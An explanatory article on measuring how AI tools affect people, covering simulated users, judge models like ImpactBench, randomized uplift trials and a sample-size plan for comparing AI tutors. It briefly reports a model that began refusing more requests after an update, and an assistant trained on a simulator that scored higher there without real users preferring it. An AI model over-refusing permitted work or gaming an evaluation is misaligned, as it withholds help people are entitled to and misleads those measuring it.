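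In the customer-service study, however, four simulators trained to imitate users or behave like people were among the least realistic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these simulators struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each role. A simulator that works for open-ended chat may therefore be poor at playing an airline passenger. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

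Claim 4 is especially hard to test with simulated users because it requires a score for users working without AI. A language model playing such a user still has its own knowledge, so its score would be weak evidence of how a person would do alone.

### Language models that judge effects on people

An evaluator can have a language model judge whether a conversation with a simulated user would be good for a real person, rather than check whether the simulated user got the right answer. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes a project of this kind by the MIT Media Lab and other institutions. The project uses 809 measures of behaviour, each of which counts as either beneficial or harmful. Helping a student reason towards a solution, for example, is beneficial. Simulated users from a range of backgrounds held 48,540 conversations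 with ten models, and a judge model decided whether each behaviour had occurred.

The models showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. The models differed more in avoiding harmful behaviour (a range of 38.6 points) than in showing beneficial behaviour (15.9 points), so their ranking depends on how much weight each kind of behaviour gets.

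Experts agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, or 0.667 out of 1 after correcting for chance. That is reasonably good, but it shows only that the judge can identify a behaviour, not that the behaviour helps or harms anyone.

Simulated students have nothing to learn and no exam to take, so conversations with them can't directly measure learning. If a chatbot gives a real student a full solution, the effect depends on whether the student copies it or studies it, which the transcript may not show. In StudentBench, the GRE tutoring trial, AI tutors differed sharply in how often they showed recommended teaching habits, but the trial found no clear differences in how much their students learned. Simulated students can also be unrealistically patient. If they answer every guiding question, teaching through questions looks better than it would with a tired teenager.

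ImpactBench can still show developers where to look for problems. Its poor results on learning fit the Turkish trial, in which students who could get answers on request did worse on the exam. But a lawyer who asks for a finished letter may want the system to write all of it, even though doing the same with a student's classwork would be harmful.

### Randomized uplift trials

Some randomized trials are cheap. Participants in the Oxford trial were paid about £2,900 in total. Costs rise when participants have to study for an hour, return a month later or have scarce skills. One researcher who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students instead because practising lawyers were too expensive.

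That example comes from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of uplift trials in fields such as biology, medicine and software engineering. The trials they discussed had a median of 110 participants. If results varied as much as in StudentBench, a trial with 55 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of nearly 9 points. It would miss a benefit of about 6 points, the size StudentBench found, roughly half the time.

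The interviewees described several difficulties that are particularly troublesome with AI, including that the model can change during the trial. One researcher found that a model started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the old version. If an update reaches only some participants, the trial mixes the effects of two products. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result applies to a changing product rather than a particular model. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, but researchers can't make them do so.

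Control groups also increasingly use AI themselves. In a drug trial, people in the control group can rarely get the drug, but almost anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. If a tool raises scores by 6 points and a fifth of the control group secretly uses something equally good, the measured difference falls to 4.8 points. The interviewees suggested blocking AI sites, lending participants restricted laptops and keeping the groups apart so that they can't share tips. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

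Excluding control participants who admit to using AI can bias the comparison, because it removes the keenest AI users from the control group but not from the AI group. A complete ban on AI may also be unrealistic if people normally use a search engine that includes AI summaries. The right comparison depends on what the tool would replace, so Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what the control group could use.

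Users' skill with AI varies too, and changes over time. One interviewee expected little benefit for someone who had never used generative AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial's result can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. Researchers can ask about experience beforehand and balance it across the groups, or train everyone first. Training makes participants' skill more similar, but the result then applies to trained users and may overstate the benefit to the public.

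Participants also know whether they have an AI, which may make them try harder or expect more. Researchers can rarely hide this when one group has no AI, but when both groups have one, it is much easier to hide which AI each group is using.

Paskov and colleagues also report a cheaper alternative to a full trial. Companies often release products in stages, so some people get a new tool later than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. Researchers could compare the two groups during the delay to estimate the tool's effect in ordinary use. But only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how willing companies would be to share such data.

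### A trial of two AI tutors

Suppose a school system wants to know which of two AI tutors, A and B, teaches algebra better. A trial might work like this:

1. Students take an algebra test without AI and report how often they use chatbots.
2. Researchers group students with similar scores and AI experience. Within each group, they randomly assign students to tutor A, tutor B or a set of practice problems with an answer key.
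3. Everyone studies the same topics for the same length of time on restricted laptops. The tutors look identical, and their developers don't change them during the trial.
4. Students immediately take an unaided test with new questions.
5. A month later, they take another unaided test with different questions of the same difficulty.

The practice group shows whether either tutor adds anything to an hour of practice, which StudentBench couldn't show. The delayed test shows whether students remember what they learned. Researchers should decide in advance which test provides the main result, or they may be tempted to emphasise whichever one favours a tutor. They should also include students who barely used their tutor in the analysis. Otherwise, a tutor that bored most of its students could look good because only the keenest were counted.

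The number of students needed for each tutor is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of students' gains and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d. In StudentBench, σ was 16.4 points. The table uses that figure and assumes that each student receives $50.

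| Difference to detect | Students per tutor | Payments for both tutor groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 170 | $17,000 |
| 2 points | about 1,050 | $105,000 |
| 1 point | about 4,200 | $420,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large costs four times as much. On a 27-question test like StudentBench's, 2 points is only about half a question, so a school might reasonably ignore a difference that small if one tutor were much cheaper. But 2 points is also about a third of the benefit that StudentBench found for AI tutoring. For a school system with 100,000 students, the $105,000 comes to about $1 per student.

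The practice group can be much smaller if the school only needs to know whether the tutors are substantially better than practice. About 150 students, at a cost of $7,500, would be enough to detect a 4-point difference between practice and either tutor.

These figures don't include staff, software or the work of writing three matched tests. They also assume that every student returns a month later. If a fifth don't, the researchers need to start with about 1,310 students per tutor to keep 1,050, and the results could still be misleading if one tutor's weaker students are more likely to drop out. Assigning whole classes to a tutor would stop friends from sharing, but it would require more students because classmates tend to get similar results.

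### Checking cheap tests against trials

Few schools or companies could run a trial this large for every new model, but they could run one occasionally to find out which cheaper tests to trust, much as a university checks an admissions test against students' later grades. Before the trial, researchers would score each tutor with a mathematics benchmark, simulated students and an LLM judge, and record what each method predicted. They would then compare the predictions with what real students learned.

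Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller version of this for AI agents. Developers would use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people complete a selection of easy and hard tasks from each area with those agents. If the agents ranked in the same order with people, the developers could trust the simulation more. Agreement among several simulators also helps, but the simulators may share faults.

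The number of models can limit these checks as much as the number of people. With two AI tutors, a worthless test would pick the better one half the time. With 12, the correlation between test scores and students' average gains would have to be at least 0.58 to be statistically significant, even if the trial measured those gains perfectly. Researchers could combine trials over several years or choose tutors with very different test scores. If the test predicts that one tutor's students will gain 10 points more than the other's and the trial finds almost no difference, the school learns a lot about the test from two tutors.

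A simulator that has predicted students' results may stop predicting them if developers start training tutors to score well with it. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator, its scores in simulation rose, but people barely preferred it to the original. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the simulator and some of its tasks private, and by repeating the trial with newer tutors.

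Researchers can also use the conversations from each trial to train a more realistic simulator, as Chang and colleagues did with ChatBench, and should then test it on tutors and students that weren't in the training data. Until a benchmark or simulator has passed such a check, it is most useful for finding obvious faults. A benchmark can rule out a tutor that often gets algebra wrong, and a few hundred simulated conversations can reveal one that gives away the answer whenever a student asks.
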